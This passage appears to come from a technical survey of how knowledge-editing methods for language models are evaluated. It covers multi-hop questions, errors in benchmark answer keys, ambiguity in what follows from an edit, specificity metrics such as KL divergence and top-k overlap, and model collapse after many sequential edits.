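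The unedited model's score matters when interpreting the score after editing. The benchmark includes only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, yet the unedited model still failed on more than half of the full questions. An editor that updated every fact perfectly might therefore reach only about 40% with this model. ROME still falls far short of that, but only about 33 of the 92 points between its score and 100% are attributable to ROME.

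### Giving credit for the answer or for the steps

The multi-hop score is lenient because it allows a model three attempts at each case. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore also reports the share of individual questions that a model answers correctly. A case that passes has one to three correct answers, so this share must be between a third of the usual score and the full score. ROME's usual score is 7.6%, so its share must be between 2.5% and 7.6%.

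A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate step. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model that still places it in Paris will correctly answer "the euro" when asked which currency a visitor needs, because both cities use it. *PokeMQA* (2023) proposed hop-wise accuracy to exclude such cases. This metric gives credit only if the model states its answer to each step and the entire chain matches the expected one. It can score only systems that break a question into readable steps, not models that answer directly.

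Neither measure shows whether it matters which step of a question uses the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. It scores the model on the edited step, the unedited step and the full question. If the model gets both steps right and the full question wrong, it has the necessary facts but fails to combine them.

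### Errors in MQuAKE's answer key

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports five kinds of error in the benchmark's data, with the following counts for the set of 3,000 cases.

| Error | Example | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| An edited case conflicts with an unedited one | One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another expects him to be Indian | 2,013 when 100 cases are edited |
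| Two edited cases conflict | One case changes the official language of Helsinki, while another expects it to be Finnish | 998 when all 3,000 are edited |
| Two edits contradict each other directly | Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang | 3 |
| The question leaves out a step | "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?", where the answer is his employer's religion | 672 |
| Duplicate cases | Same chain, edits and answer | 4 |

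The largest count is of conflicts with unedited cases, which affect only tests that include those cases. Most earlier papers, including *MQuAKE*, scored only the edited ones. The second kind of error did affect earlier results, but only when a model received many edits together. It affects a third of cases when all 3,000 are edited, 14 cases when 100 are edited, and none when each case gets a fresh model. ROME's fall to 7.6% came from tests that used a fresh model for each case, which fits with how little the correction changed that result.

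Fixing the data changed the scores of the most accurate methods the most. MeLLo, which stores edits as sentences and retrieves them while answering, scored 14.4% on the original data and 14.6% on the corrected data, using the Vicuna model and 1,000 edited cases. GWalk, Zhong and colleagues' own method, which stores edits as a graph and looks up each step there, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. The gap between the two methods roughly doubled because errors in the answer key have little effect on the score of a method whose answers are usually wrong anyway.

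With all 3,000 cases edited on Llama 3.1, GWalk's score rose from 39.6% to 71.5%. Removing the conflicts between edited cases was enough by itself to raise the score to 71.4%.

Weight editors still did badly on data without conflicts. Zhong and colleagues collected 6,334 such cases and applied the edits from at least 100 of them to each of three models. MEND scored between 7% and 13%, and ROME stayed below 1%. But ROME's result is weak evidence about ripple effects, because the accumulated edits had evidently damaged the model as a whole. When only 100 cases were edited, nearly all the test questions concerned unedited facts, and the model could not answer those either.

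### Why a change to one fact may not reach others

The formula for ROME shows why its edits don't spread as they should. Since ROME adds $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ to a layer's weights, the layer's output for any key $k$ other than the edited subject's key $k_*$ changes by

$$\Delta W k = \Lambda\,\left(k_*^T C^{-1} k\right).$$

The part in brackets is a number that measures how similar the two keys are after adjusting for how keys usually vary. It is large for "Eiffel Tower" and usually small for other subjects. The vector $\Lambda$ is always the same and moves the output towards "Rome".

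After the tower moves to Rome, for example, a question about the tallest structure in Paris should have a different answer. The key for that question comes from "Paris", so the number in brackets is small and the model will probably still name the tower. A larger number would only push the answer towards "Rome", which is also wrong. The edit contains no information about which structure in Paris is the tallest without the tower.

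Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured how ROME edits affect other facts in small models trained on invented facts about 200 entities. After an edit, the models kept at least 99% of the facts that had the same relation but a different subject, but only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject. In a 6-layer model, the edit changed the edited layer's output about five times as strongly for facts with the same subject as for facts with the same relation (19.2 against 3.8). In a 24-layer model trained on the same facts, the difference was much smaller (7.3 against 5.7), but the damage was still concentrated on the edited subject. The strength of the change at one layer therefore only partly explains the damage.

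Multi-step questions are harder to handle because they may not name the edited subject. To answer a question about "the city with Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower", a model must first work out which tower that is. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that models tend to look up facts about such implied subjects in deeper layers than they use for a direct question. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change early layers, so the model may retrieve the second fact from layers these editors left unchanged. IFMET, the editor the paper proposes, therefore also edits deeper layers, using multi-step prompts.

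If that were the main problem, composition should be harder when the edited fact comes second. In RippleEdits, ROME on GPT-J fit this pattern on popular subjects, scoring 44.1% with the edited fact first and 21.0% with it second, but not on recent facts, where the scores were 29.5% and 50.5%. The filter leaves different questions for each criterion, so these figures can't settle whether that is the main problem.

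A model can partly avoid the problem by writing out the steps. Once it has written "Eiffel Tower", the name is in the text and the edited layer can respond to it. This probably helps explain the good multi-step results that Ye and colleagues got from edited chat models.

### Was the tower moved, or was it always there?

All these tests assume that someone can say what should follow from an edit, but the request to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome leaves much of this unspecified.

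| Question | If somebody moved the tower in 2020 | If it was always in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| In which country is the tower? | Italy | Italy |
| Who is the mayor of the tower's city? | Rome's mayor | Rome's mayor |
| Where was the tower in 1950? | Paris | Rome |
| For which event did Eiffel's company build it? | The 1889 world's fair in Paris | Unclear |

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty is common and that editing research inherited it from the philosophical problem of belief revision, which is how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after accepting a new one. Under a standard theory from 1985, people should keep their beliefs consistent and give up those with the least explanatory power and informational value. But philosophers have not agreed on how to identify those beliefs.

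Many edits are compatible with several possible worlds. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to ours, but it is often unclear which one that is. Edits that deny a fact have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, that fact alone doesn't determine the new address.

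An edit request also lacks the context that people use to interpret a claim. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so, what the evidence is and whether the speaker means a replica. An editing method usually receives only a prompt and an answer. The right response may also depend on the information already in the model, which benchmarks rarely measure.

Some consequences of a new fact are only probable. If biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, their estimate of the chance that it is venomous should change, but even experts might disagree about how much. A benchmark that accepts only one answer as correct can't represent this uncertainty.

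### A test against an ideal reasoner

Because there were no agreed answers, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world in which they could calculate the answers. They generated a text of 204 million tokens from Wikidata, with rules that made some facts depend on others. For instance, where people studied affected which occupations they were likely to have. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this text, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. The Bayesian model counts the statements in the text and updates its estimates by the rules of probability.

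The Bayesian model calculates the probability of a person's occupation by considering each place where the person might have studied:

$$P(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school} \mid \text{person}).$$

As an invented example, suppose an edit raises the probability that a person attended a new school to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the old one. If 60% of people from the new school and 10% from the old one are politicians, the model should assign a probability of $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.575$ to the person being a politician. This result depends on how strongly the edit supports the new fact, so the test states how much evidence an edit represents. Hase and colleagues counted an edit either as 1,000 new observations or as enough evidence to make the new fact at least 95% likely.

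They edited the language model with LoRA and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 test cases. The most informative cases are those where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question. In these cases, the model gave the right answer to the edited prompt 100% of the time, but its accuracy on the dependent question fell from 97% to 1%. The average difference between its probabilities and the ideal ones on that question rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

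A model that kept its old answers would also score close to zero on these cases, since the edit changes the correct answer in every one. The 1% therefore suggests that the edit hardly spread. The edit also didn't make the model accept the new fact in other forms, such as a statement that the fact "is true".

The comparison has weaknesses. As the formula is written, the ideal reasoner infers a person's occupation only from where they studied and ignores any statements of the occupation in the text. Someone who had often read that a woman was a film producer would not normally conclude that she was a politician after learning that she went to a different university. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would be reasonable and that a larger language model might do better. They also tested only one editing method.

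### Consequences that logic and definitions settle

Hase and colleagues' objections apply much less to consequences that are certain. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" is the mayor of Rome, so the answer follows once we know who that is. Aliases work the same way, because "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" name the same person. Most MQuAKE questions and the composition and aliasing criteria in RippleEdits test certain consequences. Hase and colleagues distinguish these from the probable consequences in their own test.

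The certainty depends on leaving other facts unchanged. A model could also reconcile "the tower is in Rome" with "the tower is in France" by treating Rome as a city in France. Ruling out this unwanted result requires a convention that an edit should change as little else as possible. Testers rely on this convention even if they don't state it.

The convention fails when two changes are equally small. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes two people siblings. If siblings have the same father, either the first person's father must change or the second person's must. The two changes correspond to different adoptions, and they can't both be right.

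The same ambiguity appears within RippleEdits. In its example for relation specificity, making Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince should not change who Prince's mother is. But Cohen and colleagues illustrate logical generalization with a rule that a person's mother is also the mother of that person's siblings. By that rule, Nicholas Carminowe's mother should become Prince's mother. An editor could therefore fail whether it kept or changed Prince's mother, depending on which rule the tester applied.

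But ambiguity explains only a small part of the poor results. Weight editors also did badly on the recent facts in RippleEdits, which are true and have consequences anyone can look up. They scored between 15% and 29% on logical generalization. A fair test can avoid most of the ambiguity by asking only questions that have the same answer under every reasonable interpretation, such as those in the first two rows of the table about the tower. For the other questions, the edit request needs to include more detail, for example that somebody moved the tower in 2020.

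### Adding the consequences as further edits

If an edit doesn't also update the facts that follow from it, an editing method can work out those facts and add them as further edits. Dong and colleagues do this with rules taken from Wikidata, keeping those that the language model classifies as generally true. Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. A rule says that the father's spouse is the mother, so the program prompts the model for the name of Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", the program adds an edit that makes Mary the mother of Alice. A standard editing method then applies both edits together.

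They tested this on the popular subjects in RippleEdits, restoring the original model after each case. Each cell gives the percentage without the added edits, then with them.

| Model | Editor | Logical generalization | Efficacy | Subject aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 90.0 | 75.7 → 65.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | LoRA | 23.7 → 65.7 | 100 → 99.9 | 99.0 → 97.8 |
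| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | MEMIT | 22.1 → 55.8 | 99.0 → 87.4 | 59.7 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | LoRA | 17.6 → 59.6 | 100 → 100 | 99.1 → 99.1 |

Without the rules, these editors did about as badly on logical generalization in 2025 as ROME had on LLaMA. The rules roughly tripled the scores, though they also hurt MEMIT somewhat, because it has trouble storing several facts about one subject at once. But the gains may not carry over to other consequences. Dong and colleagues chose rules for the relations that RippleEdits covers, and the expected answers in RippleEdits come from similar rules applied to the same database. On multi-step questions, which the added edits did not target as directly, MEMIT on Llama 3 improved only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

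Dong and colleagues also criticise RippleEdits for relying on facts that may differ from what a model has learned. If an edit changes where someone studied, the expected answer about the person's location depends on the university's location in Wikidata. A model that places the university in another city could reason correctly and still fail. Cohen and colleagues' filter removes many such questions, and Dong and colleagues offer three further remedies: dropping the question, basing the expected answer on where the model places the university, or stating the university's location in the prompt.

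Like GWalk, other recent methods keep the edits outside the weights and look them up at each step. Their weak point is that an early mistake carries through the rest of the chain. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, by Guo, Sun and colleagues, aims to reduce this problem. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, MeLLo was looking up Twitter's chief executive but retrieved an edit about the head of CBS, so it answered the remaining step about the wrong person.

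It is hard to measure progress by comparing scores from different papers. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reports that its method, HYPE, scored 46.7% on two-step MQuAKE questions, 39.7% on three-step questions and 23.1% on four-step questions with GPT-J. It reports an average of 26.3% for ROME on the same model, more than three times the 7.6% in *MQuAKE*. Since the editor and model are the same, a gap that large must come largely from how the two papers ran the test, so HYPE's lead over ROME is meaningful only when both scores come from the 2025 paper.

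### Working back to the old fact

Facts that an edit leaves unchanged can also still imply the old answer. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) uses the example of an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to another school, Ilvermorny. The edited model may name Ilvermorny when asked directly, but it may still place Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, so a few further questions lead back to the old school.

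Baser and colleagues built 1,406 such chains of up to five questions, in which the answer to each question becomes the starting point of the next. To find the links, they had models reason step by step about a fact, and people then removed errors and added missing facts. Their metric, Indirect Fact Recovery, measures the extent to which these chains still lead to the old answer. In a case study of AlphaEdit, more than 80% of the samples still revealed the old answer.

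These may not all be failures of the editor. Relation specificity requires Harry's house to stay the same, and a test of neighbouring facts requires Gryffindor to stay at Hogwarts. If an editor meets both requirements, it is still possible to infer from Harry's house that he studied at Hogwarts, so blocking that inference means breaking one of them. Baser and colleagues measure preservation of related facts alongside recovery and find that all five editors they tested struggle to balance the two. Which fact should change depends on the purpose of the edit. An update might record that Harry changed schools, in which case his old house remains part of his history, but an edit meant to hide where he studied must also remove the house.

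## Testing what should stay the same

After an edit that changes a model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Researchers can't check everything else the model might output, so they test specificity on samples: facts about similar subjects, other facts about the edited subject, unrelated questions, and general tasks such as arithmetic.

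### Comparing two answers about a neighbour

CounterFact uses neighbourhood prompts, about other subjects that share the edited fact's old answer. For prompts $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the **neighbourhood score** is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,P(o_{\text{old}} \mid q_j) > P(o_{\text{new}} \mid q_j)\right].$$

This reverses the comparison used for efficacy. The **neighbourhood magnitude** is the average difference between the two probabilities.

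The score compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects, so it misses most kinds of drift. It detects damage only if the new object becomes more likely than the old one. Suppose a model completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" at 0.70, "London" at 0.02 and "Rome" at 0.01. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "Paris" has 0.10, "London" 0.60 and "Rome" 0.03. The model now places the Louvre in London, but it passes because "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome".

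The usual score on zsRE is top-token accuracy on a reference answer, with teacher forcing. *KLOD* (2026) instead defines locality as keeping the model's own prediction from before the edit. If a model gave the wrong date for an unrelated event before the edit and gives the same date afterward, it has perfect locality by that definition but can fail the usual zsRE test.

### Mentioning the edited fact first

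Side effects may appear only when the prompt mentions the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. The researchers call such edits "loud facts".

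Their benchmark, CounterFact+, places the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt, as does one of EVOKE's tests. For the Danielle Darrieux edit, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. The table gives neighbourhood scores after single edits.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
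|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

MEMIT scores highest among the editors on CounterFact, and fine-tuning scores highest on CounterFact+. From the first benchmark to the second, MEMIT loses 42 points, ROME loses 46, and fine-tuning loses 25. Editing doesn't cause all of this drop, because the unedited GPT-J also loses 20 points when a false statement comes before the question. The prompt alone therefore accounts for roughly half of MEMIT's and ROME's losses. Fine-tuning loses the least of the three, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues point out that it does worse than the other two on reworded prompts.

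To capture changes in words such as "Vatican", they also compare the model's whole output distribution before and after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for a prompt $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q) = \sum_{w} P_0(w \mid q)\,\log\frac{P_0(w \mid q)}{P(w \mid q)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, $P_0$ is the original model and $P$ the edited one. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The next table applies it to the Louvre, with invented numbers. The original probabilities are 0.70 for "Paris", 0.15 for "the", 0.02 for "London" and 0.01 for "Rome", and the remaining tokens don't change.

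| Paris | the | London | Rome | Passes the comparison? | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes | No | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.03 | Yes | No | 1.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.61 | No | No | 1.32 |

The divergence is almost as high for the drift to London as for the drift to Rome. But it is also fairly high in the second row, where the model may only have started writing "the centre of Paris".

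On GPT-J, adding the edited fact to the prompt raised the average divergence about elevenfold for MEMIT, fivefold for ROME and by 60% for fine-tuning. The published values are too small to be the plain sum in the formula. ROME's value on CounterFact+ is 0.000018, but ROME moved the average probability gap between the right answer and the new object from 0.11 to −0.12 on these prompts, which requires an average divergence of at least 0.02. The values may be averages over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They can still be compared within the study, but not with the divergences in later papers.

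### Reference answers that the model never gave

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* identifies three faults in specificity tests that rely on reference answers. The dataset may contain facts the model never learned. The model may give the right answer in other words, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The score may also reflect how well an answer's words fit together, so a failed edit can earn credit for "Rio de Janeiro".

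To measure how common these faults are, the paper tested an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,000 specificity questions from each dataset. GPT-5 nano judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. The last column gives the score researchers normally use on each dataset, which is the share of matching tokens for zsRE and the two-way comparison for CounterFact.

| Dataset | Model's own answer | Share of questions | Exact match (%) | Usual score (%) |
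|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agrees with the reference | 33% | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| zsRE | Disagrees | 67% | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact | Agrees with the reference | 51% | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CounterFact | Disagrees | 49% | 0.0 | 81.2 |

On zsRE, Llama 3 agreed with only a third of the reference answers, and the usual score was just three points higher on those than on the rest. The score is therefore a very poor measure of whether the model has the knowledge that an edit is supposed to preserve. Exact matching is no better, because it rejects nearly all the answers that the judge accepted.

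The evidence against CounterFact's comparison is weaker. The model preferred the reference answer in 81.2% of the cases where its own answer disagreed with it, which may partly reflect the wording of the answers. But a model can also have partial knowledge. It might complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "a matter of debate" and still correctly prefer French to English. If the edit reversed that preference, the damage would be real.

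### Measuring the drift directly

The paper's solution is to drop the reference answers and compare the edited model with its original self. It uses the KL divergence at the last token of the question, where the model is about to start its answer. Because a divergence of 0.4 means little to most readers, it adds the **top-k overlap**,

$$\frac{|S_k(q) \cap S_k^*(q)|}{k},$$

where $S_k(q)$ is the set of the original model's $k$ most probable next tokens and $S_k^*(q)$ the same set for the edited model. If four of the five most probable tokens are still among the top five, the top-5 overlap is 80%. With $k = 1$, the average over many questions is the share for which the most probable token stays the same.

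The paper then tested whether each measure responds when an editor protects other knowledge more or less strongly. MEMIT chooses its weight change $\Delta$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\left\|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j}\left\|\Delta k_j\right\|^2.$$

The first sum makes the edited subjects' keys $k_i$ produce the desired outputs $m_i$. The second, the regulariser, penalises any change to the layer's output for a sample of other keys $k_j$. A larger $\lambda$ increases this penalty. The paper varied $\lambda$ from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value of 15,000, and for each value made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once in Llama 3.

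| $\lambda$ | Neighbourhood score (%) | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap (%) | Top-10 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

Across the five settings, the neighbourhood score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 while the divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552. With the weakest protection, the most probable next token changed for about a quarter of the questions. Anyone looking only at the neighbourhood score would conclude that the edits had hardly any side effects.

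On zsRE, the usual score even rose, from 38.5% for the unedited model to 42.9% with the weakest protection, while the top-1 overlap fell to 29.4%. The score probably rose because zsRE's edits taught the model to begin with a bare name or date, as the reference answers do. If so, this change of style also explains some of the fall in overlap, and the model may have lost less knowledge than 29.4% suggests.

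The neighbourhood score does better on other models. Over the same range of settings, it fell from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL and from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5. Even on Llama 3, it reversed only one of the 15 possible pairs among the table's six rows. Its main weakness is therefore that the differences can be too small to notice, especially with a small sample of questions.

The paper acknowledges two limits. First, the measures cover only the first token of the answer, so they miss changes later in the answer and can't detect when two different openings lead to the same answer. Second, the regulariser is an imperfect standard because its strength does not fully determine how much knowledge survives. The sweep also somewhat favours the new measures, since the regulariser limits changes in a layer's output and the divergence measures changes in the model's output. A test on questions where people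 had marked real damage would be more convincing.

Other researchers have begun to use these measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports divergence and top-1, top-5 and top-10 overlap alongside the usual specificity score. Jung and colleagues keep the reference answers but score specificity both with supplied tokens and with free generation.

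### Other facts about the edited subject

Neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, although ROME and MEMIT are most likely to damage other facts about that subject. The results for these facts depend heavily on the test. ROME scored 6.8% on them in EVOKE, but 78.9% in results that Hsueh and colleagues compiled, where MEMIT scored 86.8% and fine-tuning 12.9%. Their survey also covers a test that, much like CounterFact+, puts the edited fact next to an unrelated question. Fine-tuning did worst on that test, with 9.5% against 60.5% for MEMIT, although it did best on CounterFact+. Fine-tuning has many variants, which may account for the difference.

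Questions with several right answers need a separate check, because an edit can make one answer so likely that the model stops giving the others. The survey reports how often an edited model overlooks more than half of the right answers. This happened in 70% of cases with MEMIT, 78% with ROME and 97% with fine-tuning.

A subject may also need more than one edit, for example when a footballer changes both club and country. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that later edits to a subject can undo earlier ones. CounterFact can hardly reveal this because it averages 1.1 edits per subject. The paper's benchmark, S2RKE, has 22,064 edits for 4,503 subjects, with at least three for each.

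They first used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Efficacy and paraphrase generalization fell as the number per subject rose, but the neighbourhood score did not change. Neither did perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

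A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Two common checks for side effects failed to detect the loss of newly edited facts.

To test whether later edits were responsible, Duan and colleagues compared sequences whose first and last edits concerned the same subject with sequences where they did not. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. The effect appeared with ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a relative of MEMIT), but not with the other three editors tested, which were generally less effective to begin with.

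The cause is how these editors compute keys. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then edits the tower's completion date to 1920. Both edits take their key from the last token of the tower's name, so they have nearly the same key $k$. After the first edit, the layer's weight matrix $W$ satisfies $Wk = v_1$, where $v_1$ makes the model output "Rome". The second edit changes $W$ so that $Wk = v_2$. One key can have only one output, so $v_2$ replaces $v_1$, and the model keeps the new location only if $v_2$ also happens to encode it. Duan and colleagues confirmed that the keys of two edits to one subject point in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity is close to 1).

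### A thousand edits in one model

Side effects that are negligible after one edit can accumulate in sequential editing, which applies edits to the same model one after another. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits this way and then let the models write their own answers. The table gives efficacy and specificity, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Editor | Llama 2: efficacy | Llama 2: specificity | Mistral: efficacy | Mistral: specificity | Llama 3: efficacy | Llama 3: specificity |
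|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.531 | 0.072 | 0.454 | 0.204 | 0.229 | 0.004 |
| MEND | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | – |
| ROME | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.104 |

GRACE has perfect specificity on all three models, but its efficacy is about 0.02. An editor that did nothing would also have perfect specificity, so the score means little unless efficacy is reported beside it. FT-M keeps more of the edits than any other method but preserves almost nothing else, and the damage is worst in Llama 3.

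The paper's averages hide both results. The text reports an average efficacy of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but the table's figures average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%. GRACE accounts for most of the 21.3% average specificity, and the other methods average about 4%.

Later edits also erase earlier ones. Yang and colleagues split 100 edits into five batches of 20, applied them to Llama 3 with MEMIT, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply, and each new batch was less successful than the first had been.

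Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best with all 1,000 edits made together, but hurt FT-M, which did best with one edit at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because MEMIT works out the change for each fact separately before combining the changes, while FT-M minimises the average error over the batch and may neglect individual facts. No batch size brought either method above 30% for 1,000 edits. A paper that reports "1,000 edits" therefore also needs to state how many were made at a time.

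### Why repeated edits make a model collapse

Model collapse is the point at which accumulated edits ruin a model's output in general. Liu and colleagues, in their work on norm anchors, trace it to steady growth in the edited weights. In a simplified version of ROME's update, the $n$th edit replaces a layer's old output $v_{\text{old}}$ for the key $k$ with $v_{\text{new}}$, which changes the squared size of the weight matrix to

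$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

The matrix grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one. In the experiments, both outputs became longer as the matrix grew, but the new ones lengthened faster. Each edit therefore tends to make the next one larger, and the matrix grows roughly exponentially. For example, if every edit added 0.5% to the squared size, 1,000 edits would multiply it by almost 150. The later layers then receive values far outside the range they received in training.

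Liu and colleagues' remedy, norm-anchor scaling, sets every new output to a fixed length $\tau$, which they measure by making trial edits to the original model. The new outputs no longer grow with the matrix, so the matrix's size levels off. With this change, MEMIT's combined CounterFact score stayed above 60, the threshold for collapse, for about 1,500 edits instead of 400, and AlphaEdit's for more than 20,000 instead of about 4,000. Single edits worked about as well as before, so the gain doesn't come from weakening each edit.

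The two datasets lead to very different conclusions about what the edits left unchanged. The table shows specificity on Llama 3 after about 20,000 sequential edits from each dataset.

| Editor | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 32.1 |
| Norm-anchor scaling | 60.4 | 32.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.0 | 1.6 |
| UltraEdit | 43.9 | 50.3 |

Norm-anchor scaling lost 29 points on CounterFact's test but none on zsRE's. UltraEdit seems to have ruined the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects on CounterFact and greatly improved its unrelated knowledge on zsRE. The zsRE improvement is probably another case of edits teaching the model the answer format. AlphaEdit's 50.0 on CounterFact is no better than chance, and its 1.6 on zsRE confirms that the model had collapsed.

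CounterFact's figures may also overstate the damage from long sequences of edits. If someone applies every edit in the dataset, a neighbour in one record can be the edited subject in another, so its answer should change.

### Testing general ability

An edited model can answer questions about the Louvre correctly and still be worse at arithmetic or reading than before the edit, so researchers also run standard benchmarks on edited models. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA.

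After fewer than 20 sequential edits, most editors left the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 roughly as capable as before. KN, which changes individual neurons, did serious damage in fewer than ten edits, while PMET caused little loss even after hundreds. When an editor caused harm, scores fell by a similar amount on all four benchmarks, which suggests general damage rather than the loss of particular facts. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

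Li and colleagues also compared six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models lost their abilities more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. Models trained to follow instructions declined more slowly than their base versions.

Scores on two safety benchmarks, one for truthfulness and one for recognising toxic text, fell after a few dozen edits. With many editing methods, they had risen again by 100 edits. Li and colleagues attribute this rise to the disruption of the model's knowledge. A higher score on a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence of recovery, because a badly damaged model that answers at random can outscore one that is consistently wrong.

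Many editing papers use tasks from GLUE, an older collection with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3's scores on such tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits, whether the editor was MEMIT, AlphaEdit or either of two related ones. Random guessing on a two-way task should get about half the answers right, so a score near zero suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers. These tasks detect a collapse well, but their answers are only a word or two long, so they are much less useful for testing whether a model can still write a coherent page or solve a problem in several steps.

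Jung and colleagues use a wider set of five benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, instruction following and whether the edited model still declines to answer when it should. The last test matters because editing repeatedly trains a model to give a definite answer.

### Editors built to last

Several papers from 2026 try to keep a model usable through thousands of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that editors which survive long sequences, such as UltraEdit and RLEdit, share one step. Before computing a weight change, they take a vector $z$ that combines the layer's input with the gradient of the error and rescale each component:

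$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}.$$

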